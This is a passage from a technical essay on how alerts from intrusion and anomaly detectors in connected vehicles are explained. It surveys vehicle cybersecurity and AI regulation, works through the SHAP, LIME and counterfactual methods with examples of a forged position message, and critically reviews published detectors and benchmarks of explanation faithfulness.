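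The approval authority would see the event only in a periodic report, if at all. The authority has to decide whether the manufacturer's protection against forged messages still works, and one well-explained alert is weak evidence for that decision. Detection rates in staged attacks, the number of similar events across the fleet and a record of what the manufacturer changed would be more informative, though they would not have helped the driver.

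### What advocates of explainable driving claim

The general case for explanations in vehicles comes mostly from research on driving decisions, such as why a car turned or braked. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) lists five purposes for explanations in cars where one learned model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 84 publications and groups the benefits of explanation by who receives them.

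| Claimed benefit | Made by | Job |
|---|---|---|
| "Explain to control": people on board can take over in critical situations | Atakishiyev and colleagues | Live intervention |
| "Explain to enhance": looking back reveals errors and sensor faults that engineers can correct | Atakishiyev and colleagues | Reconstruction, then validation of the fix |
| "Explain to defend": security weaknesses come to light | Atakishiyev and colleagues | Validation |
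| "Explain to adapt": engineers learn from rare situations on the road | Atakishiyev and colleagues | Validation of later versions |
| "Explain to comply": authorities can assess decisions against the rules | Atakishiyev and colleagues | Compliance |
| Developers can find and debug malfunctions | Kuznietsov and colleagues | Validation |
| Users can match their trust to what the car can do | Kuznietsov and colleagues | Live intervention |
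| Regulators and others can trace decisions and assess liability | Kuznietsov and colleagues | Reconstruction and compliance |

Neither list includes alert triage, the job in which people deal with alerts all day. The omission is understandable, since both papers are about driving, and driving decisions aren't queued for an analyst to review. Anyone who cites this literature to support explaining security alerts is therefore relying on claims about other kinds of work.

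The argument for live explanations rests on examples such as a misread speed sign. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla Model S read it as 85 and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a passenger or backup driver might have intervened if the dashboard had shown "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating". This is plausible, because an adult would probably know that 85 was absurd for that road. The forged position is a harder case because a stopped car in the lane would not seem absurd, so the driver would have to see that the lane was empty. Even with the speed sign, an explanation would help only if someone read it in time, and the McAfee demonstration tested the car's vision, not anyone's response to an explanation.

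The same paper allows milliseconds for delivering a warning about a sudden obstacle, seconds for explaining what the car has perceived, seconds to minutes for planned manoeuvres, and anything from minutes to years for analysis after a trip. These categories separate the driver's needs from the investigator's quite well, but they don't distinguish an investigator from an approval authority, since both may take months even though they decide different things.

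Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss reconstruction through a thought experiment called the Molly problem, in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl named Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. They argue that only an accurate log of actions paired with explanations seems likely to reveal the cause. They divide the investigation into three phases. The first covers whether the car obeyed the speed limit, detected Molly and braked before the collision. The second covers whether it registered the collision and stopped at the moment of impact, and the third whether it alerted the emergency services afterwards.

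Stored speed, brake commands, object lists and call records would answer most of these questions without an explanation method. An explanation becomes useful if the record shows that the cameras captured Molly clearly and the software still didn't react. Even then, it has to describe what the software computed, not just give a plausible account of the scene.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much these can differ. The team gave Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, six driving scenes of 4 to 12 seconds and asked why the car acted as it did. In one scene the car drove through a red light, and the model answered that the light had turned green. Video-LLaVA had no access to whatever controlled the car, only the footage and the question, so even a correct answer would have been a guess about the cause. Atakishiyev and colleagues call a wrong action with a wrong explanation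 the most undesirable combination. In an accident log, a confident statement that the light was green could mislead investigators.

Kuznietsov and colleagues distinguish between justifiable, explainable and traceable systems. A decision is *justifiable* if someone can say why it was good without saying how the system computed it. A system is *explainable* if its output comes with an account of the reasoning, which may not match the actual causes. It is *traceable* if an outside auditor can follow the whole causal chain from input to output, and they hold that no system relying on a black box qualifies. A justification can be enough for a driver, but an investigator asking why an alert came late wants traceability, which, on these definitions, no explanation added to a black-box detector can provide.

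They reach a similar conclusion about post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. Such explanations are useful, but not sufficient where regulations or courts demand safe and trustworthy AI. Vela and Pellicer disagree, at least for their own system, and hold that SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method, meets all three of their forensic requirements. Some of the disagreement comes from the models. Vela and Pellicer use a model built from decision trees, for which a version of SHAP can calculate attributions exactly, while the review deals largely with neural networks, for which such methods usually approximate them.

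The review also describes avoiding the dispute by having a simple, readable monitor check the black box while the car is driving. Such a monitor is almost an anomaly detector itself. If it used a written rule to compare reported positions with radar, the driver's display and the investigator's log could both show which rule was triggered. Like other rule-based systems, it would miss anomalies that its rules don't cover.

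### What the rules require

The main vehicle rules and standards call for detection, stored data, tests and documented arguments, and mostly leave the choice of technique to the manufacturer. None of them appears to require explanations of individual alerts.

UNECE Regulation 155 deals most directly with the alerts. It requires manufacturers to detect attacks, monitor vehicles and keep forensic data, which supports triage and reconstruction. Manufacturers must also report the results of their monitoring at least once a year and confirm that their protections still work. The regulation does not require anyone to give a driver, an analyst or the authority the reasons for an alert. A manufacturer could therefore use a black-box detector and still comply, if it stored the right data and its tests and documents satisfied the authority.

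The regulation relies mainly on authentication to counter the forged position message. Under its annex, the vehicle "shall verify the authenticity and integrity" of the messages it receives, which stops an outsider from inventing a car. But a valid digital signature shows only who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, so the message still passes if the parked car signs its own false position with its genuine key. For malicious messages inside the vehicle, such as those on the CAN bus, the annex says only that detection measures "should be considered".

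The approval procedure does address secrecy, one of the sources of opacity that Burrell described. If information is a trade secret, the manufacturer or its supplier must still give the authority enough of it, in confidence, to carry out the checks. The authority tests a sample of the protections and must refuse approval if it lacks the information to assess the vehicle type. On that basis, it could presumably ask how a detector works. The provision gives no such access to security analysts or accident investigators.

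ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, sets out processes for monitoring, evaluating security events and responding to incidents, but expressly doesn't prescribe particular technologies. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says on its web page *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to the standard. A company therefore needs a procedure for deciding what an event means, but it can base that procedure on logs and expert judgement, without a computed explanation.

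ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024, although Kuznietsov and colleagues describe it as still in development. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard, and it helps manufacturers argue that a learned component is safe enough. It mainly addresses errors and shortcomings of the component itself, so it is much more relevant to validation than to the triage of attacks. Explanations can be part of the evidence for the safety argument, but that is a different use from attaching one to every alert.

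In June 2026 a UN forum approved the newest rules, which cover automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The regulation for countries that use type approval, provisionally numbered 185, isn't yet in force. According to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

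Regulation 185 and its draft guidance concern validation and compliance. The regulation depends less on pass-or-fail tests than older vehicle rules do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and reporting, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. The draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers the structure of the safety case and the thresholds above which manufacturers must report an occurrence.

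For reconstruction, the drafting has concentrated on recorded data. A May 2026 proposal for the parallel global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets the recording window for camera images at seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In the forged-message crash, such images would probably show a clear lane and a car parked on the shoulder. An investigator could use them to establish that the reported position was false, without any explanation of the detector's output.

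In an update on end-to-end driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan reported that governments and industry regard explainability and root cause analysis as important. It proposed exploring explainability further as a foundation for finding and correcting causes. This suggests that Regulation 185 does not already contain a settled duty to explain individual outputs. The proposal also concerns reconstruction, so a rule based on it might not help drivers or analysts.

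Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act read most like a duty to explain. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. It also calls for them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system by accepting its output when it is wrong. Explaining alerts could help a company comply with both articles, but neither requires an explanation for each output.

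Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Article 2(2) exempts products regulated under certain older EU laws, including those on vehicle type approval and general vehicle safety, from most of the Act. Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules about AI safety components. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles already set criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept and specify which data from vehicles in use must go to the authorities. Future versions could add requirements modelled on Articles 13 and 14, and manufacturers' obligations would then depend on the wording of those versions.

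The 2026 amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay makes little difference to a detector in a type-approved car, because Articles 13 and 14 would not have bound its manufacturer directly on the old dates either.

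The Act contains one right to an explanation of an individual decision, in Article 86. People can use it when a decision that significantly affects them is based on a high-risk system from the list of sensitive uses. That list includes safety components used to manage road traffic, but Article 86 excludes the entry that covers them. A driver whose car braked in response to a forged message therefore couldn't use it to demand the reasons for the alert.

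## How an alert from a detector is explained

There are two main ways to explain an alert. A post-hoc method treats the detector as a black box, reruns it on altered copies of the flagged data and infers from the scores which inputs mattered. The alternative is to design the detector to compute a separate score for each signal or message field, so that these scores also serve as the explanation. Some recent projects also use a language model to turn such output into sentences.

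### Dividing the score among the inputs

The best-known post-hoc method for vehicle detectors is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The shares it assigns to the inputs are Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players who had cooperated. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the detector's score is the payoff. The share of input $i$ is

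$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the detector is given only the inputs in $S$. The bracket is the change in the score when input $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

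Most detectors can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills in values from reference data, often a sample of the training traffic, and averages the resulting scores.

Suppose a detector receives only a car's reported speed and position, and gives a score of 0.9 to any car standing where cars don't normally stand and 0.1 to everything else. The forged message that puts a parked car in a live lane then scores 0.9.

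Suppose also that the reference data are a mixture of ordinary traffic, in which three messages out of eight come from standing cars. To get the score for position alone, SHAP keeps the flagged position and fills in speeds from the reference messages. The average is 3/8 × 0.9 + 5/8 × 0.1 = 0.4. For speed alone, it keeps the speed of zero and fills in positions. If a quarter of these are places where cars don't normally stand, the average is 0.3. With neither input, SHAP simply scores the reference messages, which are all normal and get 0.1. The shares are then

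$$\phi_{\text{speed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.4) = 0.35,$$

$$\phi_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.3) = 0.45.$$

The contributions of 0.35 and 0.45 add up to 0.8, the difference between the flagged message's score of 0.9 and the reference average of 0.1. Analysts often see this as a waterfall plot, a bar chart that starts at the average and adds each contribution in turn to reach the message's score.

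Suppose someone replaces the reference data with messages recorded in the queue at a junction. Three-quarters of these messages come from standing cars, and all come from places where standing is normal.

| Inputs kept from the flagged message | Score, mixed traffic | Score, junction queue |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Speed alone | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Position alone | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
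| **Share of speed** | **0.35** | **0.10** |
| **Share of position** | **0.45** | **0.70** |

The detector and the alert are the same as before, but position now appears to matter seven times as much as speed. In fact the alert needs both inputs, since a moving car in that lane or a standing car on the shoulder would have scored 0.1. Both sets of shares are calculated correctly, but one compares the message with mixed traffic and the other with a queue, where standing still is normal. An analyst who sees only two bars can't tell which comparison produced them.

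Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score has three properties they considered desirable. The shares plus the reference average must equal the score, a missing input must get no share, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof takes the scores $v(S)$ as given, so it doesn't help choose the reference data.

Vela and Pellicer want investigators to put waterfall plots in forensic reports. They also caution that SHAP values describe how inputs relate to a model's predictions, not what caused an event, and can't prove on their own that anyone acted with malicious intent.

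### What SHAP approximates and why it is slow

Two inputs form four groups, and each additional input doubles the number. The six inputs of the VeReMi detectors form 64 groups, and the ten features of the Sensor data form 1,024. A detector with 107 inputs would have about $1.6 \times 10^{32}$ groups. Each group also needs an average over the reference data. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), which deals with ordinary computer networks, uses 100 reference samples. With 100 samples, an exact calculation for one alert from a ten-input detector would take 102,400 runs.

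Computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), so no known method is fast for every model. Practical versions of SHAP for arbitrary models therefore sample some groups of input features and estimate the rest.

SHAP usually makes another approximation when it fills in missing inputs. By Lundberg and Lee's definition, if only the speed is known, the missing position should be drawn from traffic at that speed. Enough matching traffic is hard to find when many inputs are known, so the usual shortcut is to assume the inputs are independent and draw the missing ones from any reference message, as in the worked example.

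In a car, the detector's inputs are far from independent. For example, SHAP might keep a dashboard speed of 100 km/h and fill in wheel speeds from a parked car, a combination that no working car would produce. Anomaly detectors are designed to give such combinations high scores, so SHAP's attributions may partly reflect impossible data that SHAP itself created.

A shortcut that needs less computation is to replace each missing input with its average, which is accurate if the model is linear. In the example, the average speed of mixed traffic is that of a moving car, so position alone would score 0.1 instead of 0.4. The average of many positions also might not be on a road.

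### Imitating the detector near one alert

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method fits a simple model that imitates the detector in the neighbourhood of one alert. It has four steps:

1. **Perturb.** Make many copies of the flagged message and switch off a random selection of inputs in each.
2. **Query.** Run the detector on every copy and record the scores.
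3. **Weight.** Give more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. **Fit.** Fit a linear model with a limited number of inputs to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Suppose switching off an input in the forged-position example gives the same scores as mixed traffic did. If a copy's weight halves with each input switched off, the best-fitting line has a coefficient of 0.40 for speed and 0.50 for position. If the weight falls to a tenth each time, the coefficients become 0.47 and 0.57. Somebody has to choose how fast the weight falls, and no choice is obviously right.

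The coefficients also don't add up the way Shapley values do. With the halving weights, the linear fit predicts 0.87 for the flagged message, while the detector gave it 0.9. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular choice of weights makes LIME's linear fit produce Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, is based on this result.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain an output from a model with 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining an output from a large image network took about ten minutes. Current hardware is much faster, but the time needed still grows with the size of the detector and the number of copies. Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah report in *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* that LIME was faster than SHAP for almost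 all their vehicle detectors.

Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits of LIME. It can describe only what its switches control. If they turn message fields on and off but can't change the time between messages, LIME can't show that the timing set off the alert. LIME also works poorly where the detector is strongly non-linear close to the alert, as in the forged-position example, because a straight line can't represent an alert that occurs only when two conditions are both met. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. The analyst would then at least know not to rely on the coefficients when the fit is poor.

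Both methods explain one alert at a time. Vela and Pellicer summarize a whole detector by ranking its inputs by the average size of their SHAP values over all predictions. *Explainable AI for Network Intrusion Detection in Modern In-Vehicle Networks* (Tian and Wang, 2026) and Fu (2026) also use Trustee, which fits a decision tree that imitates a CAN detector across many inputs. Tian and Wang add Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that follows the score along a path from a reference input to the flagged one. Its results, like those of SHAP, depend on the choice of reference.

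### Changes that would have prevented the alert

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the data that would have kept the detector quiet. If $x$ is the flagged message, $s$ the anomaly score and $\tau$ the threshold, the method searches for the altered message $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x') \le \tau,$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change. With a threshold of 0.5, the forged position message has two simple counterfactuals. There would have been no alert if the standing car had reported a position 3.5 metres to the side, on the shoulder, or if the car in the lane had been moving. Which change is smaller depends on how $d$ converts metres into kilometres per hour, so the designer has to set an exchange rate.

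Together, the two counterfactuals show that the alert needed both inputs, which the SHAP bars do not show. They also reveal that the detector would miss a forged car reported as moving along the lane at 5 km/h, which could still make an automated car brake. Both an attacker and an engineer preparing the detector for release would want to know about this weakness.

But a real car might not be able to send the altered message. A car moving at 50 km/h would have changed position by its next message, a tenth of a second later, so "no alert if it had been moving" is true of the detector but describes an impossible sequence of messages.

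*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) uses Shapley values to find the factors that count for or against a classification. This narrows the search when there are many inputs, but the result again depends on the reference data. With the junction queue as reference, speed has a share of only 0.10 and might look like a poor candidate for change, even though changing it would cancel the alert.

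### Reconstruction error in X-CANIDS

In *X-CANIDS*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2023) built the explanation into the detector. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. They trained it on attack-free recordings from a 2017 Hyundai Sonata, mostly from drives in Seoul. Because the network learned only from normal traffic, it tends to restore abnormal traffic badly.

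X-CANIDS first decodes the bytes of CAN messages into 107 signals, such as speed, engine revolutions and coolant temperature. It takes a snapshot of all of them every 5 milliseconds and collects 150 snapshots, or three-quarters of a second of driving. The network squeezes these 16,050 numbers into 250 and then tries to restore them. For signal $i$, with $S_{ji}$ as its value in snapshot $j$ and $S'_{ji}$ as the restored value, the reconstruction error and its ratio to the normal limit are

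$$l_i = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}(S_{ji}-S'_{ji})^2, \qquad r_i = \frac{l_i}{\theta_i}.$$

The limit $\theta_i$ is the signal's average error in training plus three standard deviations. If the largest ratio exceeds 28.2, the detector raises an alert and reports the signal with that ratio as the suspect. The detector needs no separate explanation method, because the ratio that triggers the alert already belongs to a signal.

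X-CANIDS reached an AUC of 0.9929. When Jeong and colleagues forged messages in 35 streams, one at a time, its F1 was above 0.99 for all but four streams, in both fabrication and masquerade attacks. It missed about 96% of the attack data in one stream from the power steering. In attacks that silence a control unit, it caught only a third of the data on average, because it keeps the last value it received from each unit and that value still looks legitimate. Jeong and colleagues point out that simply counting messages would catch these attacks.

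Six simulated attacks illustrate the explanations. In a masquerade attack that falsified the speed shown to the driver, the forged speed signal correctly had the highest ratio. The four wheel-speed signals also had high ratios, although the attack had not altered them, because they no longer matched the forged speed.

In an attack with random messages, nearly every signal exceeded the threshold, and the top-ranked suspect was always the odometer. An analyst who saw only the top suspect might have investigated the odometer, but the full list would have suggested random messages.

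The explanation was most misleading when the attacker silenced a stream of engine data. A speed value in that stream froze at 68 km/h, and the alert appeared when the car's true speed moved away from 68 and stopped when it returned. An analyst would see an abnormal speed signal and could easily look for forged speed messages, when in fact messages had stopped arriving.

On an embedded computer made for vehicles, X-CANIDS raised an alert within 38 to 73 milliseconds and used about 2.7 gigabytes of memory. This is too slow to block messages that arrive every 10 milliseconds, but the explanation comes with the alert, whereas SHAP would take much longer to produce one. If SHAP sampled 2,000 groups of signals and used 100 reference recordings, it would need 200,000 runs of the detector, or about 100 seconds per alert at the highest speed Jeong and colleagues measured. That would be too long for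 a safety driver, though an analyst with five minutes could wait.

Tian and Wang turn an autoencoder's errors into p-values, which show how often normal traffic has an error at least as large. This puts all the inputs on a common scale. In their data, the pattern of p-values distinguished message floods from random messages, but forged and replayed messages were hard to tell apart.

### Surprise per field in X-SPUR

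X-SPUR, by Kim and Jeong, explains an alert on automotive Ethernet by averaging surprisal scores within each protocol field, such as the destination port or the message length. A surprisal score measures how unexpected a token was. The packets can have up to 180 fields, so the explanation is quite detailed.

Some of the results are easy to read. In a flood of forged CAN messages carried over Ethernet, the destination port was 60000, which never appears in the normal traffic. The port's surprisal was close to 12, so the model had assigned it a probability of about one in 160,000. When an attacker replayed old messages, the ports and addresses were valid and only the content stood out.

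Alerts about forged clock signals are harder to interpret. Normal clock traffic alternates between messages of 60 and 90 bytes, while the attack sends one 60-byte message after another. X-SPUR marks the message length as surprising, although 60 bytes is normal. The analyst has to notice that the 90-byte messages are missing.

The explanation is weakest for the attack that the detector catches least often. X-SPUR missed at most 0.14% of the windows in four types of attack, but 15.8% of the windows with injected video frames. These frames disturb a timestamp that is hard to predict even in normal traffic, so no field clearly stands out. The detector catches most of the injected frames only because it averages scores over 63 overlapping windows, and without averaging it missed 97% of them at the same threshold setting. The evidence for such an alert is therefore spread over many windows, and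 the fields of any one window explain little of it.

These fields also trigger false alerts in normal traffic. X-SPUR raised false alerts on 0.81% of normal windows, and two video streams accounted for 5,869 of the 9,646 false alerts. The same group of fields carries the evidence of injected video, so an analyst could see much the same explanation for an attack and for a harmless video stream. The explanation would be more useful to an engineer, because most of the false alerts point to one cause.

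A separately trained X-SPUR reached an AUC of 0.9923 on the data from the 2020 electric car. Its explanations need no additional model, but the detector has 98.5 million parameters, about 340 times as many as AERO, an earlier detector for the same kind of network. AERO missed only 2.4% of the injected video, but tracing its score to individual fields requires an additional method.

X-SPUR processed 228 windows a second on an embedded computer, while the test traffic produced 1,973. Kim and Jeong enabled it to keep up by shortening the input and checking one window for every 12 packets, which lowered the AUC on the original data from 0.9987 to 0.9962. The standard version also has a delay, typically about half a second, because its averaging requires later packets.

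### Explanations written by language models

In *Natural Language-Based Explainable Intrusion Detection for Vehicular Networks*, Machado, Scherer and colleagues (2026) use decision trees to look for attacks on a car's CAN bus and Wi-Fi. SHAP computes how much each input contributed to the detector's output, and a language model turns these contributions into text for people without machine-learning expertise.

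In one example, GPT-4 wrote that a high value in a Wi-Fi duration field "suggests abnormal channel occupancy" and linked this pattern to Evil Twin attacks, in which a rogue access point imitates a genuine one. SHAP can identify the field and how much it contributed to the detector's output, but the claim that the pattern is typical of Evil Twin attacks must come from the detector's label or the language model's general knowledge. GPT-4 presents both kinds of information in the same confident tone.

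Machado and colleagues conclude that the approach gives accurate, auditable narratives, but an auditor would still need the SHAP values next to the text to check which parts came from the detector. They list X-CANIDS as having no explainable AI, presumably because it uses no separate explanation technique. Jeong and colleagues call a detector explainable if its result shows which signal or control unit is under attack, a test that seems more useful to an analyst.

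A language model could instead read the traffic itself. *CAN-QA* (Chen, Deevi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 33,128 questions about short stretches of CAN traffic, such as which timing pattern fits best. Seven small open models picked up simple statistical regularities but struggled with timing and with questions that combined several conditions. Larger models may do better, but the test was easier than real work in one respect, because the text given to the models marked which messages belonged to an attack, and an analyst has no such marker.

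For perception systems, *WIP*, by Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, proposes giving a language model structured data about the scene and the official American manual on traffic signs. The model could then explain that a sign is suspicious because it breaks the rules for where such signs belong. This would be useful context that no feature attribution could provide, but it wouldn't explain how a detector reached its score. Other projects use language models only for detection. In *CANMentor*, by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), a model in the cloud sends scores for each type of attack to the car, without reasons.

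### What the overseer sees

The table shows what each method might display for the forged position message. The SHAP and LIME figures come from the worked example with mixed traffic. The last three rows are invented, on the assumption that such a detector has been built for position messages.

| Method | Possible display | What the reader still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Position +0.45, speed +0.35 | Which traffic the message was compared with, and whether the inputs matter only in combination |
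| LIME | Position +0.50, speed +0.40 | How well the simple model fits |
| Counterfactual | No alert if the car had been on the shoulder | Whether the car really was on the shoulder |
| Reconstruction error | Position error 41 times the normal limit | What position the model expected, and why |
| Surprisal | Position field 9.2 (about 1 in 10,000) | Whether something this rare is also harmful |
| Language model | "A stationary vehicle reports a position in a live lane, which suggests falsified data." | Which parts of the sentence come from the detector |

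A car that had really broken down in the lane could send exactly the same message, which would produce the same six displays. The detector receives only the reported speed and position, so no explanation of its score can show whether the message is forged or the car has really broken down.

Readers can understand inputs named "speed" and "position", but CAN detectors often work on raw bytes. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) treats the eight data bytes of a message, labelled D0 to D7, as separate inputs. An attribution for such a detector might be "D3 +0.41". From this, an analyst can see which byte to examine, but not whether it contains a speed, a temperature or a counter.

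A file called a CAN database lists the bits that make up each signal and how to convert them into units. As Koltai and colleagues explain, manufacturers usually keep these files confidential. A manufacturer's own analysts can look up what D3 means, but an outside auditor or accident investigator may have to ask for the file or reconstruct it from recorded traffic. Researchers have the same problem. Machado and colleagues note that the meaning of most of the 12 attributes in one widely used CAN dataset is unknown, which limits what SHAP can contribute.

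Bytes are a poor unit for explaining an alert. In the Sonata, one eight-byte message holds the speeds of all four wheels, two checksum values and two counters. A single byte can contain part of a wheel speed and part of a counter, so attributing an alert to that byte doesn't show which one mattered.

X-CANIDS avoids this by decoding the messages before the detector sees them, which also improved detection in Jeong and colleagues' tests. Jeong and colleagues used a database published by the driver-assistance company Comma.ai, because automatic methods for working out the contents of messages weren't precise enough for hundreds of signals. Some of the decoded names still need a specialist to interpret them. When an attacker forged the engine speed, the most suspicious signal was "556_PID_0Ch", and an analyst would have to know that 0C is the standard diagnostic code for engine speed.

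## Whether explanations report what the detector does

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model relied on. For the detector that learned from badly planned test drives that a hot engine means an attack, the faithful explanation of an alert is "coolant temperature". An engineer needs this answer to find the defect, although an analyst might conclude that the explanation tool is broken, because coolant has nothing to do with forged messages. "Messages arriving too fast" would sound more plausible but would hide the defect.

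People can easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Bhusal and colleagues showed a malware expert with more than ten years' experience how eight explanation methods ranked the features behind a classifier's decisions on malicious PDF files. The expert would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first. This rule selects explanations that agree with the expert, so if the classifier had relied on an irrelevant feature, the rule would have rejected the methods that revealed it.

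An explanation can also be stable, meaning it is the same each time for the same input, without reporting what the detector does. A program that gave "wheel speed" as the explanation for every alert would be perfectly stable. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured both properties for detectors on ordinary computer networks. SHAP's top features were the same on every run for all three types of detector. But the correlation between a feature's share of the credit and the effect of replacing that feature with its average was only 0.58 to 0.79, where 1 would be perfect.

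Nor does faithfulness make an alert correct. The coolant explanation stays faithful whether or not somebody is attacking the car.

### An early benchmark on vehicle data

Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah compared SHAP and LIME on their six detectors and two datasets, using six measures from earlier work on computer security. The table's sparsity and stability figures are averages over the six detectors.

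| Measure | What it checks | VeReMi | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Detector's accuracy without the top-ranked inputs | SHAP: about 0.68. LIME: 0.67, but 0.75 for the random forest | Falls for every model except the neural network |
| Sparsity | Whether a few inputs get most of the credit | SHAP 0.74, LIME 0.61 | SHAP 0.68, LIME 0.62 |
| Stability | Share of top inputs that recur for the same message | SHAP 0.83, LIME 0.72 | SHAP 0.80, LIME 0.57 |
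| Efficiency | Time to explain AdaBoost's verdicts | 50,000 messages: SHAP 14,101 minutes, LIME 71 | 3,000 samples: SHAP 1,202 minutes, LIME 5 |
| Robustness | Whether a rigged model can hide its reasons | Both misled | Both misled |
| Completeness | Whether changing the top five inputs flips the verdict (normal / anomalous) | SHAP 80% / 90%, LIME 90% / 90% | SHAP 100% / 90%, LIME 100% / 80% |

The paper awards one point per measure. SHAP gets three points and LIME gets two, and neither gets the point for completeness. Speed therefore counts as much as any measure of whether an explanation is true.

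No safety driver or analyst saw any of the explanations, and the paper lists ethics review and informed consent as "not applicable". It still claims that safety drivers can put more trust in a more stable method.

The published algorithm for descriptive accuracy, the measure that sounds closest to faithfulness, removes the top inputs and then retrains the detector. Suppose a detector relies on the front-left wheel speed and ignores the front-right one, which is nearly always the same. SHAP correctly identifies the front-left speed as the top input. Without that input, the retrained detector learns to use the front-right speed and its accuracy doesn't change, so a correct explanation gets the worst possible score. The test measures how much an input contributes to performance on the task, which would help a manufacturer decide which sensors to keep, but it provides little evidence of what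 the original detector relied on.

The VeReMi result is also subject to a floor effect. With four of the six inputs removed, most models have an accuracy of 0.67 or 0.68, and a program that always answered "normal" would get 0.67. The random forest is the only model with a sizeable difference between SHAP and LIME at that point.

Explanations can score well on sparsity and stability even when there is nothing to explain. SHAP's explanations of the VeReMi support vector machine had the highest sparsity in the study, 0.95, and perfect stability scores, but that detector very likely labeled everything "normal". If its output never changed, none of the inputs influenced it, and ranking them by influence is meaningless. The sparsity figure is also inconsistent with the published formula, which scales the scores so that the top input always gets 1. With six inputs, this caps sparsity at about 0.84,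 so either the figure is wrong or the calculation differed from the description.

The paper gives two contradictory definitions of its test score. Its algorithm counts the messages whose verdict stays the same after the changes, while its results section counts those whose verdict flips, so 80% under one definition would be 20% under the other. The discussion only makes sense if a flip is a success. Even then, the test is easy to pass on VeReMi because it may change five of the six inputs. A random ranking would leave out only one input, so it would probably pass nearly as often as the explanation's ranking.

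### Tests that leave the detector alone

A better test keeps the trained detector fixed and changes only its inputs. Tian and Wang did this in their 2026 thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, with neural networks trained on two sets of CAN recordings from real cars. They masked the inputs in the order of importance given by each explanation method and tracked how quickly the detector got worse. On the CAN-MIRGU recordings, Integrated Gradients did best by a wide margin, and masking the 15 inputs it ranked highest reduced the detector to random guessing. On the can-train-and-test recordings, the detector's confidence fell quickly whichever method ranked the inputs, with SHAP slightly ahead.

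The computer-network results are less consistent. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, the average correlation for neural detectors was 0.63 with SHAP but only 0.28 with LIME. For a LIME variant adapted to network protocols, it was −0.07, so that variant's attributions had no useful relation to what the detector did.

Masking, like SHAP, can create combinations of values that no working car would send, and the detector's reaction to them may be a poor guide to how it handles real traffic. Retraining avoids these combinations but tests a different model.

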